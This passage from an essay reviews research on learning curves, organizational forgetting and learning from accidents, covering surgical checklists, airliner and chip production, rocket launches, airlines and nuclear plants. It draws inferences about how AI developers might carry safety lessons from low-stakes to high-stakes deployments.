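A better explanation may be that staff in Ontario treated the checklist as a formality. Nearly all the hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province required no formal team training. After June 2010 the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where, after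 the checklist became compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Patients whose teams fully completed it had 77% lower odds of dying than patients before it was introduced, and the other patients showed no improvement. Teams are probably most likely to skip steps when a patient is already in serious trouble, so that comparison overstates the checklist's benefit. But apart from the eight-hospital study, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checks covering the whole hospital stay.

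The checklist may also never have worked as well as it first seemed to. Staff in the eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching them, and people often work more carefully when observed. Publication bias may have distorted the later evidence too. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. If each hospital had written up its own results, the six with fewer complications would have found a journal more easily. Neither study was a randomized trial, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected the results in either direction.

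Other research hasn't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies of the WHO checklist, includes a study of 426 hospitals in 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates in individual countries. By contrast, *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* associates a version adapted for heart surgery with 62% fewer deaths at one hospital. The evidence is thin even for moving checklists between hospital departments. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* found only two studies in emergency departments, both at high risk of bias.

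The checklist probably does some good where teams use it in earnest, and much less where a ministry merely requires them to report using it. It spread to thousands of hospitals within a few years, much faster than any evidence about the conditions it needs. AI developers who hope to carry methods from low-stakes uses to high-stakes ones could be misled by similar records, since Ontario's looked excellent and a count of the teams that had adopted the checklist would have shown almost complete success.

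### When experience elsewhere does harm

Research on corporate acquisitions suggests that experience from elsewhere can make performance worse. Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999), in *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance*, analysed 449 acquisitions and judged each by how the buyer's share price moved around the announcement. Performance followed a U shape. Buyers with a little experience did worse than buyers with none, and only those with a good deal of experience did better. Buyers also did better when the target resembled companies they had bought before.

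Haleblian and Finkelstein's explanation is that a company applies the lessons of its first acquisition to the next one whether or not they fit. A manufacturer that has successfully merged two factories and cut the duplicate jobs might do the same after buying an advertising agency, and lose the people whose ideas it bought the agency for. As managers make more deals, they learn which lessons apply where. In *Understanding Acquisition Performance* (2002), Finkelstein and Haleblian found that companies' second acquisitions tended to do worse than their first, which they attributed to routines carried over from one deal to another that they didn't suit.

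This amounts to a negative transfer rate in the formula for experience, so an organization with a little of the wrong kind of experience would do better to start from scratch. This seems plausible for safety. Beginners in a control room ask for help and double-check because they know they are beginners, but a team with two successful years on another product may feel no need to.

The acquisition results have limitations, though. Companies are more likely to attempt a second acquisition if the first went well. Some of those first deals will have gone well by luck, so the second would look worse on average even if nobody had learned anything harmful. This doesn't explain why dissimilar targets did worse, but companies may look outside their industry when they have run out of good deals inside it. Share prices around an announcement also reflect what investors expect, which may differ from how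 the deal turns out.

The Ontario study contains one result of this kind in safety. After hospitals introduced the checklist, the odds of a complication rose to about two and a half times their earlier level among patients having ambulatory surgery, but hardly changed among patients who stayed in hospital. Urbach and colleagues offer no explanation. The increase may not be real, because they examined many subgroups and identified complications from hospital billing and discharge records, which are a rough guide. If it is real, a checklist designed for major operations may have taken up time and attention in minor ones, where the dangers were different.

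## Transfer between products, and loss over time

AI developers usually replace one model with the next, or adapt a model for new customers, and keep most of their staff and tools. They seldom move directly from chatbots to power grids. The closest equivalents in manufacturing are firms that released new versions of their existing products. Economists who studied such firms found anything from substantial transfer of experience to none, and they disagree even more about how long experience lasts.

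### Two lengths of one airliner

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984 and lost several billion dollars on them. It gave Benkard its records of the labour that went into each aircraft. The records are informative because production ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft a year as the airlines' fortunes changed.

The first 112 aircraft followed the usual learning curve. The 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. Wright's formula can't explain this rise, because cumulative output never falls.

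Benkard considered several ordinary explanations for the second peak in hours per aircraft, but none accounted for it well. The peak came more than two years after the strike at Lockheed in the last three months of 1977. It also came when output was high again, whereas keeping idle workers on the payroll during the slump would have raised hours per aircraft most when output was lowest. The pace of production didn't explain much either, because higher output went with fewer hours per aircraft in the first half of the programme and more in the second.

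That left forgetting and incomplete transfer, which are hard to separate because both could have raised costs at about the same time. Output was very low by 1977, and in 1978 Lockheed introduced a shorter version, the L-1011-500, with two fewer doors and a different galley and cargo compartment. Benkard could separate the two effects with a formula that counts experience separately for each version, because they would have affected labour hours differently.

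The short version of the aircraft took more and more labour for about two years, even though production was speeding up, and hours for the longer version rose too. Forgetting explains this better than incomplete transfer alone, which would have added hours to the first few short aircraft and then fewer as workers got used to the new tasks. But the hours for the two versions also converged over time, as they should if workers start out less practised at the new version and then catch up.

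Benkard's preferred estimates are that 70% of experience transfers between versions and that a firm retains 96% of its experience each month, or about 61% after a year. When he assumed complete transfer, estimated retention fell to 95.2% a month, or about 55% after a year, because the model then attributed some of the new version's extra labour to forgetting. Under the preferred estimates, the first short aircraft took about 25% more labour than another long one would have. If Lockheed had gone on to build the two versions in equal numbers, each would have continued to need about 11% more labour than if it had built only one version.

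The effect of a slowdown can be larger. Suppose a firm has experience equivalent to building 60 aircraft and cuts production to six a year. At Lockheed's retention rate, its experience falls to about 30 aircraft in two years, even though the total number it has built keeps rising. By Benkard's estimate of the learning curve, each aircraft then takes about 54% more labour.

Benkard thought 70% was surprisingly low for two lengths of one airliner that the same plants built together. He treated it as an upper bound on transfer between different aircraft programmes, since experience should carry over even less to a different airliner. This is sensible, but he didn't measure transfer between programmes because he had data on only one. The 70% estimate is also less precise than the retention rate. Its margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and alternative versions of his statistical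 model gave figures up to 79%.

An unusual union contract may have caused some of the forgetting. Lockheed had to offer openings to existing employees where possible, and in a layoff senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones. Filling one opening could lead as many as ten people to change jobs, so even workers who stayed at Lockheed for years could be moved out of jobs they were good at.

Other economists doubt that Lockheed forgot very much. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes research by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked on aircraft costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They looked at strikes, when assembly workers are away but managers and supervisors stay. Costs at both companies rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal, which suggests that individual workers got rusty but the organization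 didn't forget. They then modelled costs using strikes, parts shortages, and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance, because airlines sometimes demand that the manufacturer repair grounded aircraft with parts from unfinished ones. The model closely matched the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without including organizational forgetting, and it left forgetting a much smaller role in the L-1011's costs.

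A strike is a mild test, because the same workers return after a few weeks or months. The point about parts is more serious, because shortages are likely when a manufacturer raises production quickly, as Lockheed was doing around the second peak. However, Kleiner and colleagues had no data on Lockheed's shortages and had to use a stand-in. Benkard estimated both rates partly from the same rise in hours, so if shortages caused much of that rise, the 70% estimate for transfer could also be too high or too low.

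### Generations of memory chips

Each generation of DRAM chip holds four times as much data as the one before, and firms often start making a new generation while still producing the old one. Irwin and Klenow used this overlap to estimate how much making a chip of the previous generation adds to a firm's experience with the new one.

| New chip | Transfer rate from the previous generation |
|---|---|
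| 16K | 36% |
| 16K, five-volt version | practically none |
| 64K | 31%, but not statistically significant |
| 256K | none |
| 1M | 13% |
| 4M | none |
| 16M | none |

Transfer was large enough to matter and statistically distinguishable from zero in only two of the seven cases. This surprised people in the industry, who called DRAMs "technology drivers" because they believed that making them lowered the cost of later memory chips and of other chips. The pattern of entry supports Irwin and Klenow's finding. Seven firms without DRAM experience entered the market with the 64K chip, just as five experienced firms left. Transfer may be limited because much of the improvement in yield (the share of chips that work) comes from refining the photomasks, the stencils that print a circuit onto silicon, and each mask is specific to one product.

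Both the positive and the negative results are less certain than the table suggests. In the two cases where Irwin and Klenow found transfer, the estimated learning rate also rose sharply, from 29% to 44% for the 16K chip and from 18% to 35% for the 1M chip. A steep curve with a head start and a gentler curve without one can both explain the same fall in cost, and the data may not distinguish them well. The 1M chip is also the one for which learning nearly vanished once Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time. Among the negative results, it is hard to believe that firms learned practically nothing about the five-volt 16K chip from making the original. Irwin and Klenow's method allows each firm a fixed cost advantage in each generation, so it may have counted some of the skill that firms brought from the original chip as part of that fixed advantage.

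Gruber found the opposite for EPROMs, chips that keep their contents without power and that users can erase and rewrite. Learning between generations was "pervasive", and Gruber suggests that this learning could explain why Intel led the EPROM market through several generations.

The products may really differ. If successive EPROMs had more of their design and production process in common than successive DRAMs, more experience would have carried over. Intel's long lead and the turnover among DRAM makers fit this explanation. But Intel could also have stayed ahead because of patents, loyal customers or better engineers, and a lasting advantage like that is easy to mistake for experience that carries over. Transfer between generations probably varies a lot even within one industry, so a developer can't safely assume it will be high just because the new product has the same name and purpose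 as the old one.

Experience that carries over may not last beyond one generation. *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) examines which chipmakers adopted a new production process. Firms that had experience with the immediately preceding process were more likely to adopt the new one, but experience with older processes made no detectable difference. This is only indirect evidence about skill, because a firm can adopt a process without running it well.

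### Inside the plant

The studies of chips treat a whole firm as one unit. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) draws on ten years of weekly records from a single factory that made high-technology hardware components, as well as interviews with its managers and engineers and time spent on the production floor. The factory made five generations of its main product, thousands of variations for particular customers, and small numbers of physically quite different products.

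Egelman and colleagues found that knowledge passed quickly from older generations of the factory's main product to newer ones, and that productivity improved when the factory made several generations at once. They found no significant transfer between the main product and unrelated products made in the same factory. Customization lowered productivity. A new generation probably raised many familiar problems in a slightly different form, while each special order brought its own exceptions, so workers learned little from it that helped with the next.

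Some variety may still help people learn. Egelman and colleagues cite an experiment by Schilling and colleagues in which people learned faster from a mix of related tasks than from repeating one task or doing unrelated ones. If this holds for safety teams, a developer would learn more from several moderately different low-stakes uses than from extensive experience with one.

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) used detailed records from hundreds of processes along a car factory's assembly line. When the factory added a second shift, the new crew's defect rate started close to the level the first shift had reached by then. Levitt and colleagues concluded that workers were important for discovering lessons, but that most of the knowledge was not stored in the workers themselves. This fits with the factory's systems for measuring and correcting problems,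 since a repaired machine or a changed procedure helps whoever works there next.

In at least one case, a new variant of the car caused more problems than new workers did. Defects on the first variant increased when the factory raised production of a second, but the second was unaffected when a third was introduced.

Firms can also lose experience when they move production of the same product to a new place. Chipmakers often develop a manufacturing process on one production line, then move it to another factory. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that some of what engineers learn during development is specific to the development line, so the firm effectively loses it in the move. Firms did better if they had a dedicated process development facility, located it near the factory, and installed the same equipment in both.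 Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (2001), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, likewise conclude that a successful introduction depends on replicating complex routines within the firm. Written instructions presumably leave out some of what makes a process work.

Hatch and Mowery also found that the learning curve came from deliberate efforts to raise yields and cut costs, rather than simply from making more chips. Those efforts depended on a limited number of engineers. When a new process was introduced, engineers left existing processes to fix its problems, which disrupted learning on the existing ones.

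### How fast organizations forget

Most of the early evidence for organizational forgetting came from wartime shipyards. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that knowledge gained through production "depreciates rapidly", so cumulative output greatly overstates what an organization still knows. Their estimates imply that a yard which stopped building ships would lose most of its experience within a year. They didn't find that hiring and firing explained the loss.

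Thompson later found much less forgetting, and possibly none, using fuller records that made it possible to allow for changes in the mix of ships. If a yard switches from a simple ship to a complicated one, output per worker falls, and the fall may look like forgetting in a study that counts all ships alike. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the blogger kingcnut quotes César Hidalgo, who studies how knowledge grows and spreads, as putting Thompson's estimates at 3% to 6% a month, compared with 15% to 25% in the earlier study.

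| Study | Setting | Kept each month | Kept after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues | Wartime shipyards | 75–85% | 3–14% |
| Thompson | Wartime shipyards | 94–97%, possibly all | 48–69%, possibly all |
| Benkard | L-1011 airliner | 96% | 61% |
| Egelman and colleagues | High-technology components | No loss found | – |

The later shipyard estimates deserve more weight because they use better data and address a specific fault in the earlier ones. Between them, Thompson and Kleiner's group have shown that some apparent forgetting came from a change of product or a shortage of parts. Egelman and colleagues suggest that workers may also misapply what they learned on one product to another, and that the resulting loss looks like forgetting even though the workers remember the old lesson.

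Forgetting is probably real in some settings, though. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) used data on individual workers at ambulance companies to separate the effects of staff turnover from the decay of skills in people who stayed. It found organizational forgetting and attributed a sizable part of it to skill decay. Ambulance crews depend heavily on what each person can do from memory, whereas a car factory can put much of its knowledge into equipment and procedures. Benkard notes that the industries where economists had found forgetting by 2000 (aircraft, ships and franchised services) all relied on labour and had high turnover. He also suggests that aircraft workers lost skills because they rarely did some of their tasks.

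The rare tasks matter most for safety. A team that handles small faults every day will stay good at it. But if the team performs an emergency shutdown only once every three years, it may have forgotten how by the next time, and its daily record won't show this.

### Why expertise can discourage switching

*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) offers a theory of why experience transfers only partly and how this affects people's choices. In its model, a person gradually learns the best settings for a technology through practice. Each technology has a maximum productivity, so long-run growth requires switching to better ones. The best settings for the new technology are related to the old ones but not identical, so a person who switches loses some expertise, and loses more the bigger the leap.

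In a simple version of the model, expected output is

g × (1 − u − v).

Here g is the quality of the technology, u is the user's remaining uncertainty about how to operate it, and v is random variation that no amount of practice removes. After a switch to the next technology, the user's uncertainty becomes

a × u + s,

where a is the share of the old uncertainty that still matters, and s is the new uncertainty that comes from the differences between the two technologies.

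In an invented example, the old technology has a quality of 1 and the new one 1.2, while v is 0.1, a is 0.5 and s is 0.2. An expert with no uncertainty about the old technology produces 0.9 with it. Switching would raise the expert's uncertainty to 0.2 and cut output to 0.84. A novice with an uncertainty of 0.4 would produce 0.5 with the old technology and 0.6 with the new one. If both care mainly about the present, the expert keeps the old technology and the novice switches. With enough practice, the novice eventually produces 1.08, more than the expert's 0.9.

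Jovanovic and Nyarko show that the prospect of a certain and immediate drop, even a temporary one, can stop an expert from switching to a better technology. An expert who looked further ahead might accept it for the later gain. The expert can be diligent and rational and still not switch, because expertise makes the old technology more valuable to them, and most of that value disappears if the technology changes enough.

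The model gives some support to gradual deployment, because smaller steps preserve more expertise. The size of a step here is how much it changes the right way to operate the system. A modest gain in ability could still require very different safeguards, for example if an AI system starts to take actions and its developer has only had to check its text before.

### Successive AI models

None of these studies is about AI, so what follows is inference. Successive models from one developer probably resemble the generations of the main product in Egelman and colleagues' factory more than they resemble unrelated products. The models come from many of the same people, tools and training methods, so a fair amount of experience should carry over from each to the next. But even modest losses could add up quickly when releases are frequent.

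Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, carries over 70% of its lessons each time, and forgets at the rate Benkard estimated for Lockheed. Lessons from two years and four models ago would then be worth about 9% as much as fresh ones. If the developer gained the same amount of direct experience with every model, its accumulated experience would never rise much above two models' worth. The true rates for AI are unknown and could be much better, but years of deployment or billions of conversations are a poor measure of how much a developer currently knows about its newest model.

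The knowledge lost is probably mostly facts about particular systems. Skill at finding and fixing faults is more likely to last, especially if the developer builds its lessons into tests, monitoring tools and procedures, as the car factory did. Automated tests remain when staff leave or get out of practice, but a test can become irrelevant if a new model has a different fault from the one it was written to catch. The developer might then mistake a growing collection of passed tests for growing safety.

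The findings on chip factories suggest two further problems. Engineers who test a model in the laboratory learn partly about the laboratory itself, and some of that knowledge won't apply in real use unless the test conditions closely match those of the deployment. Each launch is also likely to draw safety staff away from older models that customers still use. Customers who connect a model to their own tools and data create a third problem, similar to the one special orders caused in the factory Egelman and colleagues studied, because a fault in one setup may not appear in any other.

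The expert in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model can avoid losing skill by keeping the old technology. An AI developer under competitive pressure will usually release its new system anyway, because customers can see its greater ability but not the lost safety expertise. The developer must still decide whether to change its safety methods as well. A team that has become very good at screening chatbot conversations has good reason to keep using those methods on an agent, even though unfamiliar methods may work better after some practice. The team could learn the new methods on low-stakes tasks first, but it would have to accept somewhat worse performance while it did.

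## What organizations learn from accidents

Researchers studying what organizations learn from serious failures, rather than from everyday production, need an industry that has enough failures to study and can't hide them, such as rocketry. Airlines and nuclear power have fewer disasters, but regulators record the smaller events that might have led to one.

### Launches that failed

In 2010 the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai published a study of more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. This method estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other things. In outline, their model was

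log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × S + c × F.

Here p is the chance that an organization's next launch fails, S is its experience of success, and F is its experience of failure. If c is negative, each failure makes the next one less likely. Madsen and Desai also let both kinds of experience fade over time, much as Benkard did for aircraft.

Researchers found that organizations learned from failures but hardly at all from successes. After a year, organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures and only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, they would still have about 70% of what they learned from failures after three years, but only 4% of what they learned from successes. This is probably because a failed launch forces an investigation, and investigators write down what they find. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*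 (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) gives an example from NASA. The agency did little when a piece of insulation came off the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the same fault on Columbia killed seven people and led to 29 recommended changes.

If this is right, it counts against gradual deployment. Running a writing assistant for two years without serious trouble would add a great deal to S and almost nothing to F. Low-stakes AI use produces plenty of small failures, but nobody has to investigate them, and Madsen and Desai found that organizations learned poorly from small failures and near misses. A developer could still investigate some small failures as if they had been serious, which is roughly what Desai recommends. With thousands to choose from, the developer would do best to pick those whose causes could also operate in high-stakes use.

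The finding may be partly an artefact of the statistics, though. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's study among several that count both past successes and past failures, and shows that this approach can find apparent learning when outcomes are due to chance alone. Suppose a rocket with a constant risk of failure fails on its 10th, 25th and 45th launches. Between the 10th and the 25th, the number of past failures stays at one while the number of past successes climbs, and then the rocket fails. Every run of successes ends this way, except perhaps the last. So among launches with the same number of past failures, the failure always comes when past successes are at their highest. The regression therefore estimates that past successes raise the risk of failure and, to compensate, that past failures lower it. In simulated data with no learning, the usual test found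 a significant effect about half the time, instead of the expected 5%.

The same article examines American liver transplants. The standard method again suggested that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one the method found in random data. A simpler test compares each transplant with the one before it at the same centre. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of 1.2%. Earlier deaths among the last ten transplants made no clear difference. The figures of 89% and 34% therefore deserve little weight, even if the general idea that failures teach more than successes is plausible. These results don't rule out slower learning, since a hospital may need months to change its procedures. Two deaths in a row may also have a common cause, such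 as an exhausted team.

### Airlines and the variety of causes

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked what kind of failure teaches most. They collected all 1,346 accidents and serious incidents that federal investigators had recorded for 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance. They measured the variety of an airline's causes as

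variety = −Σ Pᵢ × ln Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the share of causes that fall in category i. If every cause is in one category, the variety is zero. If the causes are split equally among four categories, it is 1.39. Haunschild and Sullivan used the previous three years of events and gave the older ones less weight.

Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer of them. The average rate was about 4 per 100,000 departures. It was about 0.9 lower for airlines with one standard deviation more variety of causes within each event, and about 1.7 lower for those with one standard deviation more variety across events.

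One airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how dissimilar accidents can lead an airline to look for a deeper cause. Within a year, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil. After either event alone, the airline might have just blamed an individual. Because the two looked different, it searched for a common cause and found a culture that put on-time departure first. Airlines with more varied events also had fewer pilot errors later, which fits this explanation, though the pilots may have learned rather than the airlines.

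Repetition was much less useful, since having many errors of one type reduced later errors of that type only among events with a single cause. Many faults in low-stakes AI use are probably simple and repetitive. A developer that sees the same invented reference ten thousand times may well learn to prevent it, but serious accidents usually happen when several things go wrong together.

The benefit of variety seems to have held for every group of airlines except the biggest carriers, which flew many types of aircraft. Their safety instead improved as the whole industry gained experience, though better technology and closer regulation could also explain this. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that complex organizations are already overloaded with varied information, and that people in one part may never hear about mistakes in another. A large AI developer with dozens of products probably resembles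 a major carrier more than a small airline with one type of plane. If so, it may learn less from the variety of its own faults than one would hope.

These results also have weaknesses. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists this study among those with similar designs. The criticism applies less directly to the variety of failures than to their number, but the two are hard to separate because airlines with more past events also tended to have more varied ones (the correlation was 0.82).

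### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, an incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio began almost exactly as the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania would eighteen months later. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, writes about it in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a record of the sequence in *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (1977). A false signal closed a valve and cut off water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. Within six minutes the remaining water was at boiling point.

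Operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the water under enough pressure not to boil. Steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into this tank, so the gauge read full while the reactor was losing water. After about 25 minutes, an operator realized that the relief valve was stuck and closed another valve to stop the leak.

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, the operators saw the same high water level and cut back the emergency pumps because they had been trained not to overfill the system. The relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, and the core partly melted.

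Davis-Besse had been running at only 9% of full power, so its core produced far less heat and the incident did no damage. It was in effect a low-stakes version of the Three Mile Island accident, on a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had recognized the danger. More than a year before the accident, the engineer warned colleagues in writing that the same event at full power could damage the core, and wanted the company to tell operators when they could safely turn off the emergency pumps. Another department worried that the new instructions might cause a different problem, and the company had still not settled the question when the accident happened. The NRC had also investigated Davis-Besse, but neither the agency nor the company told other plants' operators what to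 do.

The lesson could have been transferred, because the reactor had the same weakness at low power as at high power, and a competent engineer saw what the incident implied for a more dangerous setting. But nobody was responsible for passing it on. An AI developer could fail in the same way if one team notices a fault in a chatbot and the team preparing an agent for a power grid never hears about it, or hears about it but doesn't act because it is busy finishing a launch.

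### The industry's own inspectors

American nuclear utilities responded to the accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980, every US utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined, and by 1985 INPO had more than 400 employees. It inspects plants, accredits training programmes, helps fix recurring equipment problems and circulates lessons. According to the GAO, INPO screens events at nuclear plants for significance and alerts the whole industry to those that could happen elsewhere. Its inspectors hold plants to standards above the NRC's legal minimum.

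Utilities have a strong motive to take part in INPO. By law, US nuclear operators share the cost of a serious accident at any of their plants, and the commentator Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made them realize they were in effect insuring one another. Insuring a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible. The utilities' incentives are very different from those of the Texas oil producers who tried to stop drilling crews from passing on what they had learned.

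*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) tested whether plants ran more safely after these reforms. Reactor meltdowns are too rare to compare, so the study used unplanned outages. More than 70% of these begin with a scram, the rapid shutdown of the reactor, usually after equipment fails or an operator makes a mistake. A scram at high power strains the plant and may break something else. It also relies on the safety systems working.

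David and colleagues followed 47 plants through 5,349 periods of operation from 1976 to 1991. They used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a reactor has an unplanned outage at a given moment, provided it has run without one until then. In simplified form, the hazard after t days of operation is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α + β × x).

The baseline hazard, h₀(t), lets the risk of an outage vary over a period of operation, because outages are common in the first days after a restart and again after a long run. α has a separate value for each plant in each of three periods, and x includes the time since the last refuelling and the length of the previous outage. With these terms, we can compare each plant before and after the reforms without counting a change in its maintenance schedule as an improvement in safety.

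| Period | Average risk of an unplanned outage, compared with 1976–79 |
|---|---|
| 1980–85 | 20% lower |
| 1986–91 | 49% lower |

The timing suggests that plants didn't improve simply through age and practice. Most of the fall came after 1985, when many plants were already in their second decade and a learning curve should have flattened. But the reforms took years to complete. For example, US utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

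In absolute terms, risk fell most at the plants that had been worst. That would be expected if inspectors concentrated on those plants and taught them what better plants already did. It may also be partly luck, because plants with an unusually bad few years tend to improve anyway. David and colleagues reply that the best plants should then have got worse, and on the whole they didn't. The difference is also smaller in proportional terms, since their estimates for individual plants put the fall in risk at roughly 60% for the fifteen worst and 40% for the fifteen best.

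It is harder to say how much credit INPO deserves, because the NRC was also inspecting more closely, demanding more reports and shutting down plants it considered unsafe. In 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to assess systematically what could go wrong and how likely it was, and research described by UCLA Anderson Review suggests this helped too. Unplanned shutdowns kept falling for years. There were about 530 in 1985, and the number had dropped nearly tenfold by 2007, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*.

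In David and colleagues' sample, eleven sites had two or three reactors under the same utility, and at ten of those sites the reactors did not differ significantly in outage risk. Reactors of similar design and age differed much more when different utilities ran them. This could mean that skill belongs to the organization, and it fits with the evidence from pizza stores and drilling that experience moves most easily under one owner, though reactors on one site also tended to be nearly identical.

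### A low outage rate before a meltdown

Before 1979, Three Mile Island 1 had the lowest risk of an unplanned outage among the 47 plants, a quarter of the average. It was the twin of the reactor that melted down that year and had the same valve flaw that contributed to the accident, but the flaw hadn't caused frequent outages.

Plant operators can also reduce outages by tolerating more problems before they shut a reactor down. David and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the fall in outages, because US reactors shut down automatically when conditions leave a set range and the NRC was monitoring plants closely. But an analysis published by the NRC found no relationship between plants' outage rates and five of its safety indicators. Outages are still worth preventing because each one carries some risk, but they provide much less information about the rare combination of faults that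 melts a core.

INPO did not end close calls either. In 1985, Davis-Besse itself lost all the water supply to its steam generators. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), the NRC estimated that the core could have been uncovered within 41 minutes if operators had not corrected an initial error and restored several pieces of failed equipment. Better training since 1979 may have helped them succeed. The event was severe enough that the NRC was still teaching it more than twenty years later. One aim of its training chapter, *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater Event* (2008), is to explain why a supervisor might be reluctant to use "feed and bleed", an emergency way of cooling the core. Staff rarely practise that kind of decision in ordinary operation.

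INPO and the NRC also have to recognize a warning before they can pass it on. Blandford and May write in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* that severe accidents often follow from earlier anomalies and incidents, and that spotting these precursors takes initiative, awareness and operating experience. They define a near miss as an event inside a plant that raises the risk of core damage enough for the NRC to send an inspection team. An event therefore counts as a near miss only if someone has already understood how dangerous it was.

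### Reports without blame

Aviation had a case similar to Davis-Besse. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

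In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use it to report hazards and their own mistakes. NASA runs the system, so the reports don't go to the agency that can take away a pilot's licence. NASA's analysts remove names, issue alerts about urgent hazards and add reports to a public database. The FAA generally won't penalize a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

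The protection matters because people conceal mistakes they expect to be punished for. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes Amy Edmondson, who has asked executives what share of their organizations' failures deserve blame. They usually say 2% to 5%, but say their organizations treat 70% to 90% as blameworthy.

The system's effect is difficult to measure. Airlines have become far safer, but some of the improvement came before the system existed. According to figures that Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce, American Airlines' accidents fell from 24.8 per million departures in the late 1950s to 9.1 in the early 1970s and 3.8 in the early 1980s. Delta's rate hardly changed until the mid-1970s and then fell steeply. Aircraft, navigation and training were all improving over those decades, so neither airline's record isolates the effect of reporting.

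The number of reported incidents is no guide to safety, because it depends on people's willingness to report. When the FAA introduced computerized surveillance in 1984, reported incidents rose substantially, presumably because fewer went unrecorded. AI incident reporting would have the same problem. Reports might rise at a developer that made reporting easier and fall at one that punished staff for mistakes, even if neither's safety had changed.

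### Falcon 1 and the old rockets

SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its first three launches between 2006 and 2008 and reached orbit on the fourth. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* compares those failures with much older ones.

| Falcon 1 launch | What went wrong | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| First | An aluminium tubing connection failed | Aluminium tubing melted on an early Atlas missile |
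| Second | Sloshing propellant sent the rocket out of control | The same happened to a Jupiter missile in the 1950s |
| Third | Leftover thrust drove the first stage into the second after they separated | Atlas and Thor missiles caught up with their own payloads in the 1960s |

The first comparison is rather loose. Engineers switched to stainless steel in both cases, but the Atlas tubing melted in the engine's heat, and heat didn't cause the Falcon failure. The other two comparisons are much closer. In the third, both failures happened because propellant left in the engine's cooling passages kept producing a little thrust after shutdown.

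The Space Review blames the way the industry kept its knowledge. Few people wrote the lessons down or taught them, and companies relied on experienced engineers to speak up when someone was about to repeat an old mistake. Many of those engineers had since retired or died, and government cuts and company mergers in the 1990s had removed others. A new company with new designs had even less of this knowledge to use.

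Written lessons might not have been enough. In 1986 a Delta rocket failed because a wire rubbed against the rocket's structure and short-circuited. The industry inspected the wiring of its other rockets, ran tests, and developed new tools and procedures. Twelve years later, a Titan rocket from a different manufacturer broke up after another chafed wire briefly cut power to its guidance system.

A general approach to danger may transfer better than particular facts like these. The Space Review reports that NASA was hiring people from nuclear power and offshore drilling for their attitude to engineering. Blandford and May describe an earlier case, in which DuPont's chemical engineers designed the first large reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, in the 1940s. Because the technology was unfamiliar, the engineers relied on what they knew about chemical plants and put several independent layers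 of protection between the workers and the radioactive material.
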